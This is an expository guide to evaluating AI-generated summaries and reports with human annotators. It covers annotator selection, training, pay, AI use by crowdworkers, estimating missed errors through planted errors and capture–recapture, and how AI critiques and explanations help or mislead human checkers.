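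The table shows five of the ten sets of English-to-German translations, with each set's rank among the ten in brackets. Lower MQM scores are better.

| Translation | Crowdworkers' scores | Professionals' scores | Professionals' error marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation B | 5.31 (1) | 5.16 (1) | 0.75 (1) |
| Human translation A | 5.20 (2) | 4.90 (2) | 0.91 (2) |
| Human paraphrase | 5.04 (5) | 4.32 (3) | 1.41 (3) |
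| Best machine system | 5.11 (3) | 3.95 (4) | 2.02 (4) |
| Worst machine system | 4.85 (10) | 3.32 (10) | 2.99 (10) |

The crowdworkers scored nearly everything at about 5. Their scores for the best and worst of the ten sets differed by 0.46 points, compared with 1.84 for the professionals. In Chinese-to-English translation, they ranked one of the two human translations seventh and gave first place to a machine system that both groups of professionals ranked seventh.

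The professionals' scores and error marks produced almost the same system rankings in both language pairs, so the choice of annotators affected the rankings more than the method did. The method made more difference to individual segments, where the scores and marks had a rank correlation of only about 0.5.

The design doesn't fully isolate the effect of who did the scoring, because each segment received three scores from professionals but only one from a crowdworker. No crowdworkers marked errors, so the study can't show how much marking would have helped them. The researchers also used the professionals' marks as the standard, which favours scores from other professionals. But a preference for human translations is at least plausible on other grounds, given the quality of machine translation in 2020.

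WMT's official ranking differed even more from the professionals' ranking. Its crowdworkers scored Chinese-to-English output against a reference translation instead of the Chinese source, and ranked a human translation last of nine. The professionals who marked errors ranked it second of ten. Both the people and the method differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the crowdworkers alone.

Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers prefer literal translations because they are easy to check. This would explain why the crowdworkers gave a low ranking to the human paraphrase, whose writers had deliberately moved away from the obvious wording. Hurried annotators might likewise penalise a summary for rewording its source. Earlier studies had supported using crowdworkers to judge translations, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020)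 points out that those studies tested older, weaker systems.

### What brief training changes

Training crowdworkers at the start of the task is cheaper than hiring professionals. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* tested this with 1,170 new crowdworkers, who guessed whether a person or GPT-3 had written each of five passages. One group read instructions to look for repetition and factual problems, with a warning that grammar, spelling and style could mislead. Another practised on three passages and saw the correct answer and an explanation after each guess. A third practised on three pairs of passages, each with one by a person and one by GPT-3, and picked the one by GPT-3.

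| Training | Correct guesses | Guesses marked "definitely" | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (earlier group) | 50% | 50% | $1.25 |
| Instructions | 52% | 49% | $1.25 |
| Examples | 55% | 65% | $1.75 |
| Paired comparisons | 53% | 53% | $2.25 |

Only the training with examples raised accuracy significantly overall, and the gain wasn't significant for stories, news articles or recipes taken separately. The training had a much larger effect on what workers commented on. In samples of their comments, the share of labels about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. Workers' confidence also rose, by more than their accuracy.

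Brief training can thus direct people's attention to content without making them good at judging it. The workers were guessing who wrote a passage, so the experiment doesn't measure how well training helps people find errors. Training people to check figures against a source might help more, because it gives them a clear procedure to follow. Evaluators should still test annotators after training, because those who talk about facts and sound confident may be no more accurate than before.

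### Screening for agreement and for accuracy

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers for evaluating summaries. All had completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. The workers studied definitions and examples, explained the instructions in their own words, and then answered six yes-or-no questions about each of three summaries, including one about faithfulness. An attention check eliminated 62 workers. Only 26 agreed with the researchers on every answer or all but one.

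These workers could then do ten more tasks, about an hour's work in total, rating how well summaries captured the important information. Twelve finished, and eight of them went on to complete another 30 tasks, comparing summaries with a reference summary. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53, compared with 0.08 for unscreened workers. Removing unscreened workers who had worked too fast or done only one or two tasks barely raised the 0.08.

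The screened workers agreed with each other, but the researchers couldn't show that the workers' scores were right. On a sample of 50 questions, their scores had a correlation of 0.03 with experts' scores. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could have been anything from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' on the same sample.

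The qualification test may have been too broad to select for accuracy. Only three questions were about faithfulness, so a worker who guessed on those and got everything else right would have had a 50% chance of passing. One worker passed the test and later submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the article.

A test for content errors should therefore consist mainly of content errors, including plausible additions and misleading omissions as well as wrong numbers. It should also contain correct passages, so that marking everything doesn't earn a pass. Length matters too. Suppose one candidate finds half of all errors and another finds 80%, and each error is equally hard to find:

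| Test | Chance that the weaker candidate passes | Chance that the stronger candidate passes |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 of 5 errors | 19% | 74% |
| At least 14 of 20 errors | 6% | 91% |

Thomson and Reiter used the longer version for their basketball reports. The workers who labelled errors for *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) had passed a test of just three annotation tasks. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reviewed 500 summaries that those workers had labelled consistent and found errors in 128. Its reviewers checked candidate errors suggested by a language model, which the original workers did not have.

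### Calibration and discussion

Even qualified annotators can apply the same rules differently. Freitag and colleagues had six professional translators rate Chinese-to-English translations. The strictest gave an average of 6.27 penalty points per segment, and the most lenient gave 3.50. The best and worst machine systems differed by only 0.82 points, so differences in strictness could have distorted the ranking if each translator had not judged all ten versions of their assigned documents.

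A calibration round can reduce such differences before the main work starts. Everyone annotates the same few texts alone, then compares results with the source open, and the evaluator adds each decision to the guidelines. If Ana marks "With ridership up since travel became free" as misleading and Ben doesn't, Ana can point to the sentence about the school routes. Ben may have missed that sentence, which more careful reading would prevent. Or he may have read it but thought a summary could leave it out, in which case the guidelines need a rule for such omissions.

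According to *HaRiM+* (2022), the experts who rated summaries for SummEval, a widely used dataset, received new instructions after their first round and then agreed more closely. The English teachers in Karpinska and colleagues' study often rejected their own earlier scores when they reviewed them, which is another reason to revisit disagreements.

Annotators shouldn't settle these discussions by majority vote. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of errors in medical answers, individual annotators missed factual errors that an adjudicator later confirmed. The person who marked an error should show the evidence, and the others should check it. Hearing from junior annotators first also helps, since they may be reluctant to contradict a senior colleague.

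Agreement after a discussion is a poor measure of how reliable annotators are. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), two researchers sorting survey answers had an agreement score of 0.65 when they worked separately, and agreed on 100% after resolving their differences. Evaluators should keep the original judgments and calculate agreement from those.

### Pay and fatigue

Hourly pay removes the incentive that flat fees give annotators to skip the source, but it also rewards slow work and makes the total cost harder to predict. It suits a small team whose work the evaluator reviews regularly. On a crowdsourcing platform, where fees per item are usual, the evaluator can base the fee on a timed trial. *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) paid $5 for a block that took its own researchers about 20 minutes, or $15 an hour.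 It is better to time people who are new to the task, because they are likely to be slower than the people who designed it. A worker who needed 30 minutes for the same block would earn $10 an hour.

Part of the fee can also depend on quality. In *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020), workers earned $0.15 for a task and another $0.85 if they took at least 30 seconds, passed attention checks and explained each decision. A person can read only about 120 words in 30 seconds, so the minimum time caught only workers who rushed extremely. A bonus for each error marked would be worse, because it would encourage false alarms.

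Most workers in Schmidtová and colleagues' hotel study failed the attention checks despite higher pay. Pay motivates workers to read carefully only if someone checks their work.

Evaluators should also pay for training, calibration and qualification tests. Zhang and colleagues paid workers $1 to take their qualification test, which they estimated came to $2 an hour. Most of the 200 workers failed it and earned nothing more. Screening cost $514 in total, or about $43 for each of the twelve workers who finished, so paying candidates better would have raised the cost per recruit considerably.

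Long assignments also wear people out. Seven of the 19 workers who began Zhang and colleagues' hour of extra tasks quit before the end. Some may have found the pay too low, and quitting doesn't show that their accuracy had fallen. Evaluators can check for fatigue directly by planting errors throughout a session and seeing whether annotators catch fewer of them near the end. Short sessions and a random order of systems both help. But assignments can also be too small, because annotators need some practice before their standards settle.

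### Annotators who hand the work to a language model

Some annotators ask a chatbot to do the work. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West had 44 Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words, and estimated that the workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the 46 summaries (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). This much-quoted figure comes from a small sample and a task that chatbots do well and people find tedious.

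Newer estimates of AI use by crowd workers vary widely with the platform and the task. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on two platforms, with about 50 people on each. They suspected 8% of the workers on Prolific and 84% of those on Mechanical Turk of using AI, mainly because they copied and pasted.

*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. It matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers, all weekly ChatGPT users, with 712,930 submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT helped with only 1% of submissions, though 68% of the workers had used it for at least one. Just 5% of the workers made 64% of the assisted submissions. The data did not cover other chatbots, which most of these workers also used.

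The 1% rate of AI help covers all kinds of research tasks, but AI help was more common in longer and better-paid ones. Checking a long report against its sources is a longer, better-paid task, so the rate for it could be much higher. About half of the AI-assisted submissions involved fixed formats such as ratings and multiple-choice answers, so using these formats doesn't rule out AI help.

An annotator who uses a language model may look unusually good. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models agreed with the original human coders of published studies more closely than 165 crowdworkers did. A model could therefore help someone pass a qualification test, and several annotators who use the same model would tend to agree with each other. The evaluator would be paying for human judgments but getting a model's, which would miss any errors the model tends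 to miss. If the annotations are meant to check an AI judge, the comparison would be partly circular.

Fast work is an unreliable sign that an annotator used AI. In a survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), 28 of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use in their crowdsourced data mentioned unusually fast work as a clue. But the suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though this difference could be due to chance.

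Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the summarisation task on Prolific in July 2023. A direct request combined with a technical obstacle, such as blocked copying and pasting, cut estimated AI use from about 28% to 16%. When Xu and Malkin blocked pasting on Mechanical Turk, 29% of workers gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. Blocking pasting also hinders honest annotators who have to paste in evidence, unless the interface lets them select a sentence in the source and attach it to their verdict.

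The instructions should specify what is allowed, for example a dictionary or a web search but not a chatbot's verdict. Workers currently risk little by breaking such rules. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions where workers had used ChatGPT despite an explicit ban and researchers had already decided whether to pay. The researchers had paid for all 60. A small team that the evaluator knows is easier to supervise. The evaluator can choose a few of each person's marks and ask them, in a live conversation, to point to the evidence in the source.

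## Measuring how many errors annotators miss

Quotations and time records identify annotators who skip the work, but annotators who do the work can still miss errors. Agreement between annotators doesn't measure how many they miss. Suppose a report has 100 sentences, ten of which contain an error, and three pairs of annotators check it.

| Pair | Each annotator finds | Matching verdicts | Cohen's kappa | Errors the pair finds |
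|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mark nothing | 0 of 10 | 100% | None | 0 |
| Both find the same two obvious errors | 2 of 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 2 |
| Each finds seven, five of them the same | 7 of 10 | 96% | 0.69 | 9 |

The third pair has the lowest agreement and finds the most errors. Kappa is undefined for the first pair because observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero. To estimate an annotator's recall, an evaluator needs a set of known errors to check the annotator's work against. The evaluator can plant these errors or use ones that a second annotator found.

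### Planting errors

To plant errors, the evaluator alters some outputs like the ones under evaluation, records every change, and mixes the altered texts into the ordinary work. Suppose annotators catch 28 of 40 planted errors and also find 30 real ones:

annotator recall = planted errors found / planted errors = 28 / 40 = 0.70

estimated real errors = real errors found / annotator recall = 30 / 0.70 ≈ 43

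The annotators have therefore probably missed about 13 real errors. With only 40 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 0.55 to 0.82, which gives a range of 37 to 55 real errors. Someone has to confirm the 30 finds before dividing by recall. If the annotators had made 36 marks, six of them mistaken, dividing 36 by 0.70 would give 51 errors instead of 43.

The planted errors should resemble the ones that the system makes. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that reviewers of GPT-written summaries found eleven invented details of follow-up appointments and seven invented instructions on when to return to hospital, but only one scan wrongly reported as normal. An evaluator who planted only reversed test results would measure recall for an error that was rare in these summaries.

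*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) gives rules for planting errors. Each sentence gets at most one error, and the altered report must remain clinically plausible. A change of wording alone, such as "normal" to "unremarkable", doesn't count as an error. A report with a finding removed must still read naturally.

The rest of the text also has to be consistent with the inserted error. If a summary of the Marsby notice reads "48,000 trips, up 20% from 40,000" and the evaluator changes only the first figure to 58,000, a reader can catch the mistake by arithmetic without opening the notice. The evaluator should change 20% to 45% as well, and count the two changes as one error.

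Omissions are harder to plant because the same fact can appear in several places in a text. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed facts from notes of medical consultations to test AI judges. Of the 1,791 facts they located in the notes, 32% appeared in more than one place. They made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and 44% failed a check by AI models, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. If a patient's allergy appears under both "history" and "plan" and the evaluator deletes only one mention, an annotator who finds the other has good reason not to report an omission, and scoring that as a miss would understate recall.

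Planters can also misjudge how much an error matters. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 clinical reviewers examined 117 medical answers with planted errors, with two reviewers per answer. In 80% of the reviews, they thought the error would change the diagnosis or treatment, but the two reviewers agreed on only 69% of the answers. They disagreed most about errors such as invented evidence and overconfidence, which may leave the treatment unchanged but make a doctor too sure of it. An annotator who leaves a trivial planted error unmarked may have seen it and decided it wasn't worth reporting. Someone other than the planter should therefore grade how serious each error is, and the evaluator should calculate recall separately for the serious ones.

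### Untouched texts and false alarms

The evaluator needs to include unaltered texts to measure how often annotators mark correct content, because an annotator who highlights every sentence catches every planted error. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports, with two reading each report. They did not know which reports contained planted errors or how many.

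| Planted errors in the report | Errors logged per reading |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| 1–2 | 1.3 |
| 3–4 | 2.7 |
| 5–7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists raised only three false alarms in 32 readings of untouched reports. In the reports with the most planted errors, they logged between 60% and 84% as many errors as the researchers had planted. This only approximates recall, because the averages don't show whether each logged error was a planted one. The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but when the radiologists logged an invented finding, they graded it insignificant 71% of the time.

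An unaltered text may still contain errors. Fox and colleagues audited 98 notes clinicians wrote for two public collections of consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy with the transcript in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. An annotator who marks one of these discrepancies is correct, so an evaluator should check marks on unaltered texts against the source before counting them as false alarms.

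The number of planted errors per text can affect how carefully people read. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians examined 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes and found hallucinations in 1.47%. At that rate, about three quarters of 20-sentence notes would contain none. Annotators who see five planted errors on every page will soon expect them, and may search harder than they would in ordinary work. Planting fewer errors per text avoids this but requires more text. For example, an evaluator who plants one error in every second note needs 80 notes for 40 errors.

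It is fair to tell annotators at the start that some texts contain planted errors, without revealing which. The evaluator has to remove the altered texts from the results afterwards, and those texts should never enter a patient's record or reach anyone outside the evaluation.

### When planted errors are too easy

The estimate of 43 real errors assumes that annotators find real errors as often as planted ones. If they catch 70% of planted errors but only 50% of real ones, the 30 real errors they found imply a total of 60, so they missed 30 instead of 13.

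Planted errors are often easier to find than a model's own. Where Krishna and colleagues altered a clause, for example, annotators could find the original wording in the source. Annotators can catch some planted errors without a source, such as Wu and Aji's advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress. A model's own errors include causes and conclusions that no single sentence of the source contradicts.

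Fox and colleagues measured a gap of this kind with an AI judge, which rated notes with an error and the same notes without it. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the judge always ranked the faulty note lower, it reached 0.94 on errors the researchers had constructed and 0.83 on errors from a separate collection curated by physicians. The gap for human readers could be larger or smaller.

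One remedy is to save outputs with confirmed errors from earlier rounds, particularly errors that some annotators missed, and give them to annotators who haven't seen them. These errors are real, so they are as plausible as they were when the model made them. The saved set still excludes the errors that are hardest to find, because someone had to find each error before the evaluator could save it.

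### Comparing what two readers find

Evaluators can also estimate recall without planting errors, using a method called **capture–recapture**. Biologists use it to estimate the size of a wild animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and checking how many in a second catch are marked. In an evaluation, two people search the same text separately, and the overlap between the errors they find indicates how many both missed.

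Suppose one reader finds 20 errors, the other finds 24, and 15 are on both lists:

estimated total = (first reader's errors × second reader's errors) / shared errors = (20 × 24) / 15 = 32

The 24 errors found by the second reader can be used to test the first reader, who found 15 of them, or 62.5%. If the first reader found the same share of all errors, their 20 errors give an estimated total of 20 / 0.625 = 32. Together the readers found 20 + 24 − 15 = 29 different errors, so about three remain unseen. The estimated total is sensitive to the overlap, and would be 40 if the readers had shared 12 errors instead of 15.

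The formula assumes that a reader is no more likely to find an error the other reader found than one the other reader missed. In practice, some errors are easy for everyone to find and others are hard for everyone, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a report has 20 easy errors, each of which a reader has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones with a 10% chance. Each reader finds about 18 easy errors and two hard ones. About 16 errors, nearly all easy, are found by both readers, and the formula gives a total of about 24. Together the readers have found about 24 different errors, so they would conclude that they had found practically everything, when about 16 errors are still in the text.

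Estimating the two kinds separately would solve this in principle. But two readers who each find two of the 20 hard errors will usually have none in common, so the formula divides by zero.

Readers who discuss the text while they work, or who consult the same chatbot, also find more of the same errors than they would independently, which again makes the estimate too low. The estimate is too high if one reader concentrates on the first half of the report and the other on the second, because their lists barely overlap even if each reader finds most of the errors in one half.

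False alarms raise the estimate too. If five of the first reader's 20 marks were false alarms that the second reader didn't share, the correct estimate would be (15 × 24) / 15 = 24, not 32. The method can therefore be used only after someone has checked the marks that just one reader made.

Careful readers may disagree about what counts as an error, and the capture–recapture formula can't distinguish this from overlooking one. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed the same 250 facts that a program had suggested were missing from AI-written summaries of hospital stays. At least one clinician accepted 141 of them as meaningful omissions, and both accepted 71. The formula would give a total of up to 158, depending on how many each clinician accepted, which implies that neither had noticed as many as 17 omissions. But both had looked at every candidate and differed over which facts a summary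 needed, so the remedy is a clearer definition rather than another search.

### What clinicians miss in AI drafts

Doctors increasingly review model-drafted text, so much of the evidence on how many errors experts miss comes from medicine. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial at one children's emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children to one of two kinds of discharge documents: those that staff assembled from templates, or those that a language model drafted and a doctor reviewed. The analysis covered 117 of the children, 58 of whom had AI-drafted documents.

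Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts, which might suggest thorough checking. Their success depended heavily on the type of error.

| Error in the draft | Corrected | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 | 16 of 22 (73%) |

A doctor who has just seen the child can recognise an invented symptom, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because the abbreviation is in the record and the expansion is a real medical term. For example, "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis. None of the discrepancies in the doctors' final records was rated seriously consequential.

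The model made these errors itself, so the trial avoids the problem of planted errors that are too easy to find. However, its recall figures include only the errors that the researchers found, and any that both they and the doctors missed would lower the true recall. The trial also took place at a single hospital and had only 22 errors of each type, though the gap between 82% and 27% is unlikely to be due to chance.

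The doctors' overall recall, 24 of 44 errors (55%), hides this difference. Suppose they caught nine unsupported additions and nine wrong expansions in another batch of drafts. Dividing all 18 by the overall recall gives an estimate of 33 errors. Dividing each type by its own recall gives 11 additions and 33 wrong expansions, or 44 errors. Differences in recall can also distort comparisons between models. If one model makes obvious errors and another makes subtle ones, annotators may report fewer errors for the second even when it makes more.

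In *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026), twenty emergency doctors and trauma surgeons from four German hospitals each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5. The researchers had deliberately put false claims, along with plausible explanations, in half of the abstracts. The doctors said they would act on 23 of the 40 false abstracts and 31 of the 40 accurate ones. They rated the two kinds almost equally for accuracy.

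If declining to act counts as catching the error, the doctors caught 17 of 40, or 43%. But they also declined to act on nine accurate abstracts, so some of those 17 refusals may reflect general caution. Yesil writes that the doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. That overstates the similarity, since they acted on 58% of the false abstracts and 78% of the true ones, though 80 ratings are too few to rule out that they couldn't tell the two apart. The doctors were also asked what they would do, not to search for errors, so the results are better evidence of how plausible false claims can affect ordinary expert readers than of a trained annotator's recall.

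Experts also struggle to notice omissions when they don't have the source. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI in messages to primary-care patients, in which Biro and colleagues planted errors for physicians to catch. Without a source document, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions, about the same as for factual errors. Other published human detection rates that Fox and colleagues collected go as high as 92%. Because the tasks and access to the source vary, no single figure describes "expert recall", and evaluators have to measure it for their own task.

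Measuring reviewers' recall requires knowing, for each faulty report, whether the reviewer caught the fault. Overall rates of AI error and human approval don't provide this information. Yesil (2026), in *AI medical reports increase doctor editing workloads*, summarises a review of 101 studies of language models in medical imaging. In one large study, radiologists accepted 6,047 of 8,580 AI-written chest X-ray reports, and 1,584 of the AI reports missed critical findings. The 2,533 reports they rejected could include all of the faulty ones or none, so these totals don't show how many faulty reports the radiologists accepted.

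### What to do when recall is low

The simplest response is to add readers. If each reader independently has a 50% chance of finding each error, two readers together find 75% of the errors and three find 88%. The gain is much smaller when some errors are hard for everyone to find. The last column of this table uses the earlier example, in which each reader has a 90% chance of finding each easy error and a 10% chance of finding each hard one, and half of the errors are hard.

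| Readers | All errors equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 59% |
| 3 | 88% | 64% |
| 5 | 97% | 70% |

In the mixed case, two readers find 99% of the easy errors, but even five miss most of the hard ones. Each extra reader also adds false alarms that someone has to check. If a third reader mostly finds the same errors as the first two, the evaluator should change the task before hiring a fourth.

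A second pass can reveal missed errors by giving readers new candidates to check. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* first converted crowdworkers' comments on news summaries into a list of 1,627 separate errors. The researchers then went through the summaries again, judging possible errors that a language model suggested, and the list grew to 2,131. The first list therefore held at most about 76% of the errors, and probably less, because the second pass probably missed some too. Two people who separately judged 150 examples agreed 88% of the time, so the added errors were not just one person's opinion. The researchers discarded 181 examples in which they couldn't decide whether a suggestion was right.

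People can also do a second pass without a model's suggestions. The second reader should start with a clean copy, because someone who sees the first reader's marks may check only those marks and skim the rest. A clean copy also keeps the two searches separate, so the evaluator can use capture–recapture.

Narrower tasks help when recall is low for a particular type of error. In the children's emergency department, one person could check only the expanded abbreviations, comparing each with the original record. For the Marsby summary, one pass could cover numbers and names, another causes and comparisons, and a third could check the summary against a list of required facts.

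Fox and colleagues' experiments with AI judges suggest that a list of facts helps to find omissions mainly when each fact must be checked separately. A judge that gave each note one overall score without a list scored 0.57 at telling notes with an omission from complete ones, barely better than chance. Adding a list of facts to its instructions raised this to 0.63, and requiring a separate verdict on whether each fact was present raised it to 0.79. People may not share the judge's difficulty with omissions, since Biro and colleagues' physicians were about equally good at catching omissions and factual errors. But checking each fact separately also makes it harder for a tired annotator to skip one.

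Each narrow pass misses whatever falls outside its instructions, so at least one person should still read the whole text for unexpected problems. The evaluator can then measure recall again with new planted errors, because annotators who remember the old ones would seem to improve even if the new procedure didn't help.

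## Using AI to help the human checker

A language model can compare a summary with its source in seconds, and it often catches errors that people miss. But people who rely on it may stop checking for themselves. Evaluators can divide the work between person and model in several ways, each of which addresses one human weakness but may introduce another.

| What the model does | Example for the Marsby summary | Weakness it addresses | Weakness it can add |
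|---|---|---|---|
| Finds evidence | Shows the sentence that gives 48,000 trips | Searching a long source is slow | People read only what the model found |
| Proposes possible errors | Lists "58,000" and the traffic claim | People overlook errors | People stop searching at the end of the list |
| Writes a critique or explanation | Explains that the whole increase came on the school routes | People read a faulty sentence without seeing what is wrong | People believe a persuasive argument that is wrong |
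| Marks errors for a person to correct | Highlights "58,000" and labels it an incorrect number | Marking a text from scratch takes effort | People leave wrong marks in place |

**Automation bias** is excessive reliance on automated help. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake it causes. People can follow wrong advice, for example by marking a correct figure as an error because the model flagged it. They can also miss a problem because the model did not flag it. A related effect is **anchoring**, where a person's judgment stays too close to the first answer they see.

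### Critiques of summaries and code

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI trained a model to summarise one aspect of a passage and to criticise such summaries. They asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of passages about 2,000 to 3,800 tokens long. Some people worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model and could adopt any of them with a click.

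People with AI help found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found something to criticise in 78% of the model's own summaries, compared with 54% for people without help. Most of the extra flaws were minor, and many concerned missing information, which annotators often overlook.

Some of the extra critiques could have been false alarms. To check, the researchers had people write misleading summaries and describe the flaw they had hidden in each. Readers with AI help found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for readers without it. The summary writers judged 71% of the critiques valid when readers had help and 73% when they didn't. Because readers with help made more critiques in total, they also raised more false alarms, roughly 0.4 per summary compared with 0.2.

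People with help accepted about as many of the model's critiques as unaided people wrote. Since the total number of critiques rose by only half, people with help must have written about half as many of their own. The model may already have made the points they would have made, or they may have stopped looking sooner.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and described each one. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code for about fifty minutes per task. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than these reviewers did.

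Contractors also edited reviews written by CriticGPT. The edited reviews covered serious problems more fully than reviews by contractors alone, and about as fully as CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of unaided contractors. The contractors mostly deleted false alarms and less often added comments.

CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated flawless, most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique found a serious fault 24% of the time. Second contractors who saw no critique found a serious fault in only 6% of the answers rated flawless. This comparison exaggerates the effect of seeing a critique, because the first group included only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse to begin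 with.

### Explanations that mislead

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 Prolific workers to judge whether claims were true. The claims were difficult because their writers had tried to fool readers. Some workers saw ten relevant Wikipedia passages. Others saw a short explanation that ChatGPT had written from those passages, including its verdict on the claim. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

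Workers were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanations. They took about one minute per claim with the explanations and two and a half with the passages, so on average the explanations gave similar accuracy in less than half the time. The results are very different when claims with right and wrong explanations are separated.

| What workers saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
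|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for and against the claim | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Workers who saw a wrong explanation did worse than workers with no help at all. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Adding the passages did not significantly correct this, even though workers spent time reading them. Showing arguments for both sides reduced the harm from wrong verdicts but also removed much of the benefit from right ones. Each worker saw only four or five claims with a wrong verdict, so small differences in the last column could be chance.

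A better model would raise people's average accuracy but might not solve the problem. If the model were right 95% of the time and people reacted as they did here, they would judge about 84% of claims correctly with explanations and 78% with passages. With explanations, they would still accept about two thirds of the model's wrong verdicts. An evaluator who hires people to catch a model's mistakes needs their independent judgment most when the model is wrong.

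### Evidence without a verdict

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini to test which kinds of help people can use safely. They built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. Its verdicts were right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual Prolific workers without help.

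The researchers ran the AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. Confidence was 62% or lower for 280 sentences. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3% of the time. Giving those sentences to the workers and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

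Jain and colleagues then tested different forms of help on these difficult sentences, with a separate group of about 70 people for each. The only form that significantly improved average accuracy was search results with selected quotations, which raised it from 69.3% to 73.3%. People in this group didn't see the AI's verdict. When that verdict was right, the quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, accuracy was about the same as without help. Also showing the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but significantly lowered it when the AI was wrong.

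Combining the majority vote of people who saw quotations with the AI's confident verdicts gave 91.3% accuracy. Part of this gain may come from practice. In a later round, the workers' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their unaided majority vote with the AI's confident verdicts gave 90.3%. By then the quotations no longer improved the workers' accuracy, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they reported results on, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

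Dividing the work by confidence also means that nobody checks the AI's confident mistakes. The published figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 wrong verdicts left in the best combination were on sentences that the AI had decided alone. An evaluator who uses this method should also have people check a random sample of the confident cases.

### Evidence with suggested edits

The tool in *GENAUDIT* (Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) shows a summary beside its source, links each sentence of the summary to supporting sentences in the source, and highlights words that the source doesn't support. It also suggests edits, each of which the user can accept or reject. For the Marsby summary, it might cross out "58,000", suggest "48,000" and link to the notice's second sentence.

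The researchers tested the tool on summaries that eight models wrote of news articles, medical conversations and Reddit posts. It highlighted about 40% of the wrong words, and about 95% of the words it highlighted were wrong. These figures come from annotators who reviewed the tool's highlights and searched for other errors. If they missed errors that the tool also missed, its true recall was below 40%.

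Four people then checked 96 news summaries, half with the tool and half without, with three minutes for each. They found 62.2% of the wrong words without the tool and 79.4% with it. The researchers had chosen these four from 23 candidates for their good results in a trial, and had used a model to insert the errors. The short time limit probably made the tool more useful than it would be to a checker with more time. The recall figures also combine errors that the tool flagged with errors it missed, so they can't show whether people paid less attention to the text outside the highlights.

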